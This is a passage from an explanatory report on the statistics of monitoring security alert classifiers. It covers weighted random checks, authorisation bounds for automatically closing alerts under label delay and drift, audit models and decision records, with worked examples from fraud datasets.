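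The weighted estimate is right on average but varies widely from month to month. In about three months out of four, the team would find no attack among the ordinary events, and its estimate would be close to 3 a day. A single find among those events would add 6.5 a day. Heavier sampling is a good way to catch attacks, but the team still needs to check many events that look safe.

*When Should We Intervene at Test Time?* (2026), which tested its methods on image classifiers, warns that prioritising some cases for checking biases the feedback even before anything changes. Its system corrects for the known probability that each case is checked, reserves part of the label budget for regular checks, and briefly requests extra labels after a surprising result. A SOC could do the same by randomly checking a small, steady share of cases everywhere and temporarily raising that share wherever a check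 finds an attack.

Model scores can make the estimate more precise without making it depend on the model. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) uses a formula that starts from the model's guess for every case and adds a correction from the checked ones:

estimated attack rate = average guess + (1 / number of events) × sum, over checked events, of (label − guess) / (probability of a check)

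A label is 1 for an attack and 0 for a benign event. The average guess for the 1,000 backup alerts is 0.02. If the team checks 100 of them at random and all are benign, the correction is −0.02 and the estimate is 0%. If all 100 are attacks, the correction is +0.98 and the estimate is 100%. Even with poor guesses, the estimate has no systematic error, provided the team sets each case's probability of being checked beforehand and doesn't fit the guess for a case to that case's own label. Good guesses only reduce random variation.

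*Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) also combines a few true labels with many model-generated ones. Its monitor raises an alarm when the lower bound on the current error rate is too far above the original rate, and it guarantees a limit on false alarms. The absence of an alarm is weak evidence that the error rate is low, because with few labels the lower bound stays low even if the error rate is high. Deciding whether to permit automation therefore requires the upper bound on the error rate.

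### Deng's procedure for authorising automation

Deng turns random checks into such a permission for payment fraud. Replacing "approve" with "close" gives the version for a SOC. The main steps are:

1. Fix the scoring model, a list of candidate regions (such as all payments that score below 0.04), an error limit for each action and the probability of a random check.
2. Draw the random checks and use only those whose labels have had time to arrive.
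3. For each candidate region, count the checks and the errors in a period chosen without looking at the errors, and calculate the average age of the checks.
4. Calculate an upper bound on the past error rate and add an allowance for how much the rate may have risen since.
5. Authorise the region only if the total is within the limit. Then use the widest authorised region for approval and the widest for blocking. If the two overlap, switch off automatic blocking.
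6. Send all other cases to people, and count the random checks of automated cases in the same workload as ordinary reviews.

The test in steps 4 and 5 is

upper bound on past error rate + daily allowance × average age of the checks in days ≤ limit

This upper bound is stricter than the one that gave 149 checks, because testing 40 regions every day gives a bad region many chances to pass by luck. Deng therefore divides a 5% chance of error among all regions, both actions and all periods. With 40 candidate regions for an action, each region's share is 0.038% in the first period. To meet a 2% limit with no errors found, a region then needs 390 checks instead of 149, and by the 112th day it needs 857.

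The bound also requires every event in a region to have the same probability of being checked. A team that checks suspicious events more often would need a different bound that accounts for the weights.

### One day's decision record

Deng gives a complete record for the first test day of IEEE-CIS, a set of online payments. The candidate region contained every payment with a fraud score of 0.0373 or less. In that region, 6,643 checks had known outcomes, and 85 of them (1.28%) found fraud. The checks were 15.2 days old on average. The upper bound on the fraud rate was 1.906%, below the 2% limit, so the procedure authorised automatic approval. The evidence did not support automatic blocking at any threshold.

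Of that day's 3,267 payments, the system approved 2,777 and sent 490 to human reviewers. It also selected 308 of the approved payments for random checks, bringing the total to 798 reviews, or 24.4% of all payments. Nearly two-fifths of the reviews were checks on the automation. The full labels later showed that 41 of the 2,777 approved payments (1.48%) were fraudulent.

This authorisation used a drift allowance of zero, although the 1.906% bound describes payments from about two weeks earlier. The bound was only 0.094 percentage points below the 2% limit, so any allowance above about 0.006 points a day would have ruled out this region, though a narrower region might still have passed.

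### Results on payments, Bitcoin and account applications

Deng tested the procedure on three sets of financial transactions and on BAF, a set of synthetic applications to open bank accounts. The table gives the allowance per time unit as a percentage of the error limit. For IEEE-CIS, an allowance of 2.5% means the fraud rate may rise by 0.05 percentage points a day.

| | IEEE-CIS | ULB | Elliptic++ | BAF |
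|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cases | Online payments | Card payments | Bitcoin transactions | Account applications |
| Time unit | Day | Hour | Time step | Month |
| Limit on fraud among approved cases | 2% | 0.1% | 2% | 2% |
| Random checks | 10% | 20% | 30% | 10% |
| Automated with no allowance | 84.4% | 67.4% | 81.3% | 99.3% |
| Automated with a 0.5% allowance | 71.1% | 56.5% | 77.9% | 99.3% |
| Automated with a 2.5% allowance | 5.4% | 5.4% | 59.5% | 99.3% |
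| Automated with a 10% allowance | 0% | 0% | 0% | 99.2% |

On IEEE-CIS, a seemingly small allowance removed nearly all the automation because two weeks' worth used up 37% of the limit. Faster labels would help as much as a better model here. On Elliptic++, with 20% of cases checked, automation fell from 75.3% when labels arrived immediately to 42.4% when they took seven time steps.

Checking more payments at random can reduce the total number that people have to review. On IEEE-CIS, with labels three days late, people had to review 27.0% of payments at a checking rate of 5%, 23.2% at 10%, 29.5% at 20% and 37.6% at 30%. At 5%, there was too little evidence to automate many payments. Above 10%, the extra checks added more reviews than the extra automation saved. The best rate was different for the other datasets, so 10% is not a general recommendation.

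Chance also affected the share automated with no allowance, which ranged from about 33% to 96% on ULB depending only on which payments were randomly selected. A simpler policy, which set its threshold once from earlier checks, automated slightly less than Deng's procedure on IEEE-CIS (81.9%) but more on ULB and Elliptic++. On ULB, it automated 88.6% of payments and people reviewed 29.1% of all payments, compared with 67.4% and 46.0% for Deng's procedure. Its fraud rate was still far below the limit. The advantage of Deng's procedure is its guarantee under stated assumptions, but the tests on the three datasets did not include a sudden attack.

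Before looking at the data, Deng predicted that a 10% allowance would send every BAF application to review, but the procedure still automated 99.2% of them. One likely reason is that even approving every application would have met the limit, as noted earlier. The allowance's effect also depends on the age of the evidence. The BAF evidence was just one time unit old, so the allowance used only 10% of the limit, whereas the same setting on IEEE-CIS would have used about 150%.

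All the random checks and delays in the study were simulated, and none of the data came from a SOC. In the 100,000-event example, even a 0.1% limit would let a SOC close every event, so it would need a much lower limit and tens of thousands of checks. The method is more practical for a group of alerts in which a few percent are real.

### Why the drift allowance is a judgement

Because missing labels can hide any error rate, the allowance has to come from outside the current data. Deng tried to estimate it from earlier random checks, but each period had so few checks that the possible rise from one period to the next had a median of 8 to 16 times the entire error limit. An allowance that large would rule out all automation, though it reflects a lack of evidence more than real drift.

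If the allowance for drift is too low, the guarantee weakens by the shortfall multiplied by the age of the evidence. For example, if a team assumes no drift but the fraud rate can rise by 0.05 percentage points a day, checks that are 15.2 days old turn a 2% limit into a guarantee of only 2.76%. Deng also simulated regions whose true error rate was 5% above the limit and counted how often the procedure wrongly authorised them.

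| Allowance used | Wrong authorisations in the worst setting |
|---|---|
| None | 99.96% |
| Half of what was needed | 60.6% |
| The right amount | 4.1% |
| One and a half times what was needed | 0.05% |

Too much caution also keeps safe regions from being automated. With the largest allowance, the procedure authorised only 1.2% of the regions that really were safe, compared with 29.5% at the right allowance.

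A daily allowance suits a gradual rise in fraud better than an intruder's arrival. The attack rate among the backup account's alerts could go from 0% to 100% overnight, and no allowance that permits automation would cover that jump. A SOC that uses the procedure should therefore write down which changes its allowance covers and set separate conditions for suspending automation, such as a newly disclosed flaw in software it uses or a confirmed intrusion.

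### Learning where an old model still works

New random checks can also show which of an old model's verdicts can still be trusted. Zhou, Fathony and colleagues (2026), in *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift*, leave the old model unchanged and split the new labelled cases in half. They use the first half to train a second "audit" model to predict whether the old model was right. Its inputs can include the case's features, the old model's confidence and margin, and the distance to known cases, so it learns from current labels how to combine many of the reliability scores described earlier.

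With two classes, the audit model's output directly gives new probabilities. If the old model's verdict is "benign" and the audit model gives it a 70% chance of being right, the new probabilities are 0.70 for benign and 0.30 for malicious. The second half of the labels then calibrates a conformal method that returns sets of plausible classes. In the experiments, the sets had to include the right class 90% of the time.

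The 90% guarantee is an average over all cases, so it can hide failures in a difficult group. Zhou and colleagues made the labels unpredictable for a tenth of the new cases in synthetic data with five classes. The table shows the results with 2,000 new labels.

| Source of the probabilities | Difficult cases whose set included the right class | Average classes per set, all cases |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 46.5% | 1.2 |
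| Retrained model | 69.7% | 2.3 |
| Old model with audit model | 86.8% | 1.8 |

All three met the 90% average. The audit model did best on the difficult cases because it only had to learn where the old model failed, whereas the retrained model had to relearn all five classes. With 200 new labels, the retrained model covered more of the difficult cases (81% against 67%), but its sets contained 3.8 of the five classes on average, so they ruled out little.

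The audit model had a smaller advantage on real images of possible tumours, some of them from a new hospital. With 2,000 labels, the old model's sets included the right class for 24% of the least reliable group, compared with 90% for the audit model and 91% for retraining. Retraining again produced larger sets.

Zhou and colleagues did not test security data, and rare attacks would be a serious obstacle. In the 100,000-event example, a random sample of 2,000 closed events would have about a 10% chance of containing a missed attack, so the audit model would have almost no missed attacks to learn from. It could probably learn more from the 1,094 daily alerts, most of which are false. *Regime-Conditional Verification* gives some evidence of how many labels are needed to repair a monitor of safety classifiers after drift. The repair succeeded in 79 of 100 simulated episodes with 300 new labels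 per attempt and up to four attempts, and in 87 with as many labels as the data allowed.

### What to record for each decision

A late label is useful only if the team can connect it to the decision as the classifier made it. *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty* proposes a record with six parts: the context, the decision logic, the boundary between systems, quality indicators, any human override and the times. Solozobov developed it for fraud detection, where a payment might score 0.72 and pass because the review threshold is 0.75. If the payment turns out to be fraudulent, an investigator needs both numbers to tell whether the score was too low or the threshold too high.

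The following list adapts the idea to a SOC and adds what random checks require.

| What to record | Why it matters when the label arrives |
|---|---|
| Time, case number and related alerts | Connects the label to the decision, and prevents one intrusion from counting as hundreds of independent errors |
| The input as the classifier received it, and the versions of the model and data pipeline | Lets the team rerun the decision and find faults in the data |
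| Raw score, corrected probability and reliability scores | Shows which scores gave a warning |
| Thresholds in force and the action taken | Separates a bad score from a bad threshold |
| Why someone investigated the case and, for a random check, its selection probability | Determines the weight of the label |
| The reviewer's first judgement, and whether the reviewer had seen the verdict | Helps to measure reviewers' errors |
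| The label's source, its date and any later revision | Allows a replay that uses only the labels known at the time |

Solozobov's record includes a hash of the input, a short code that changes if the input changes. A team can use the hash to confirm that a stored input is the original, but not to recover an input that nobody stored. The selection probability is the easiest item to overlook, and teams usually can't reconstruct it later. Solozobov allows for lightweight, sampled and full records, so a SOC with limited storage could still keep full records for every random check and every automatic block.

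### When a late label arrives

The first labels to arrive aren't a representative sample. Analysts can dismiss a harmless event in minutes, but successful attacks at the supercomputing centre took 53 days on average to investigate. Suppose 1,000 random checks include 10 attacks, and after a week the team has settled 95% of the benign cases but only 2 of the attacks. The attack rate among settled cases is 0.2%, while the true rate is 1%. The team should wait until nearly all the checks from a period have labels and treat any that are still unsettled as possible errors.

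Prati and de Faria describe how to keep a running estimate until the labels arrive. Each unlabelled decision counts according to its calibrated probability of being malicious, so an event closed at 0.02 adds 0.02 to the estimated number of missed attacks. If its label turns out to be "malicious", the program subtracts 0.02 and adds 1. The program has to store the original 0.02 because a newer model might give the event 0.30, and subtracting 0.30 would make the total wrong.

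The running estimate only works if labels arrive within the period it covers. If a SOC reports performance over the last 30 days but takes 53 days to confirm an attack, few attacks will have real labels in time to replace the classifier's probabilities, and the reported performance will be based largely on those probabilities.

How the team should use a label depends on how they got it. Labels from random checks can go into the calibration set with their weights. Labels from escalated alerts can improve the estimate of how often alerts are false, but the team shouldn't use them to recalibrate the scores of closed events. The team also needs to use separate labels for different tasks, because a threshold tested on the labels used to set it will look better than it is. In a study of medical triage, *A Deployment Audit of Release-Side Risk in Conformal Triage under Prevalence Shift* (2026) keeps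 a ledger so that no label is used for more than one of three tasks: correcting for the base rate, setting thresholds and evaluating the result.

One late label shouldn't move a threshold directly. When a random check finds an attack, the team should recalculate the upper bound and withdraw the authorisation if the total exceeds the limit. An attack discovered another way, such as through a customer's complaint, has no selection probability, so it can't be included in the estimate. It is still a good reason to stop closing events of that kind automatically and to check more of them.

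Loosening a rule requires more care than tightening one. If analysts keep marking one type of alert as benign, a system may learn to suppress it, and an attacker could deliberately trigger harmless alerts to get that type suppressed. Ndichu and colleagues found no formal, auditable way of feeding outcomes back into detectors that avoids such blind spots. A partial safeguard is to keep randomly checking every suppressed alert type, at a rate that analysts' feedback can't reduce to zero.

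When a late label is "malicious", the team should also reopen related past verdicts. Suppose it learns in June that an intruder took over the backup account on 3 March. It should search for every event involving that account since 3 March, along with closed events that share the intruder's address or tools, and change their labels from "benign" to "unknown" until someone has investigated them. It should keep the original verdicts and dates for later replays. Any attacks it finds should go into the training data but not the random sample, because the team found them by following a lead.
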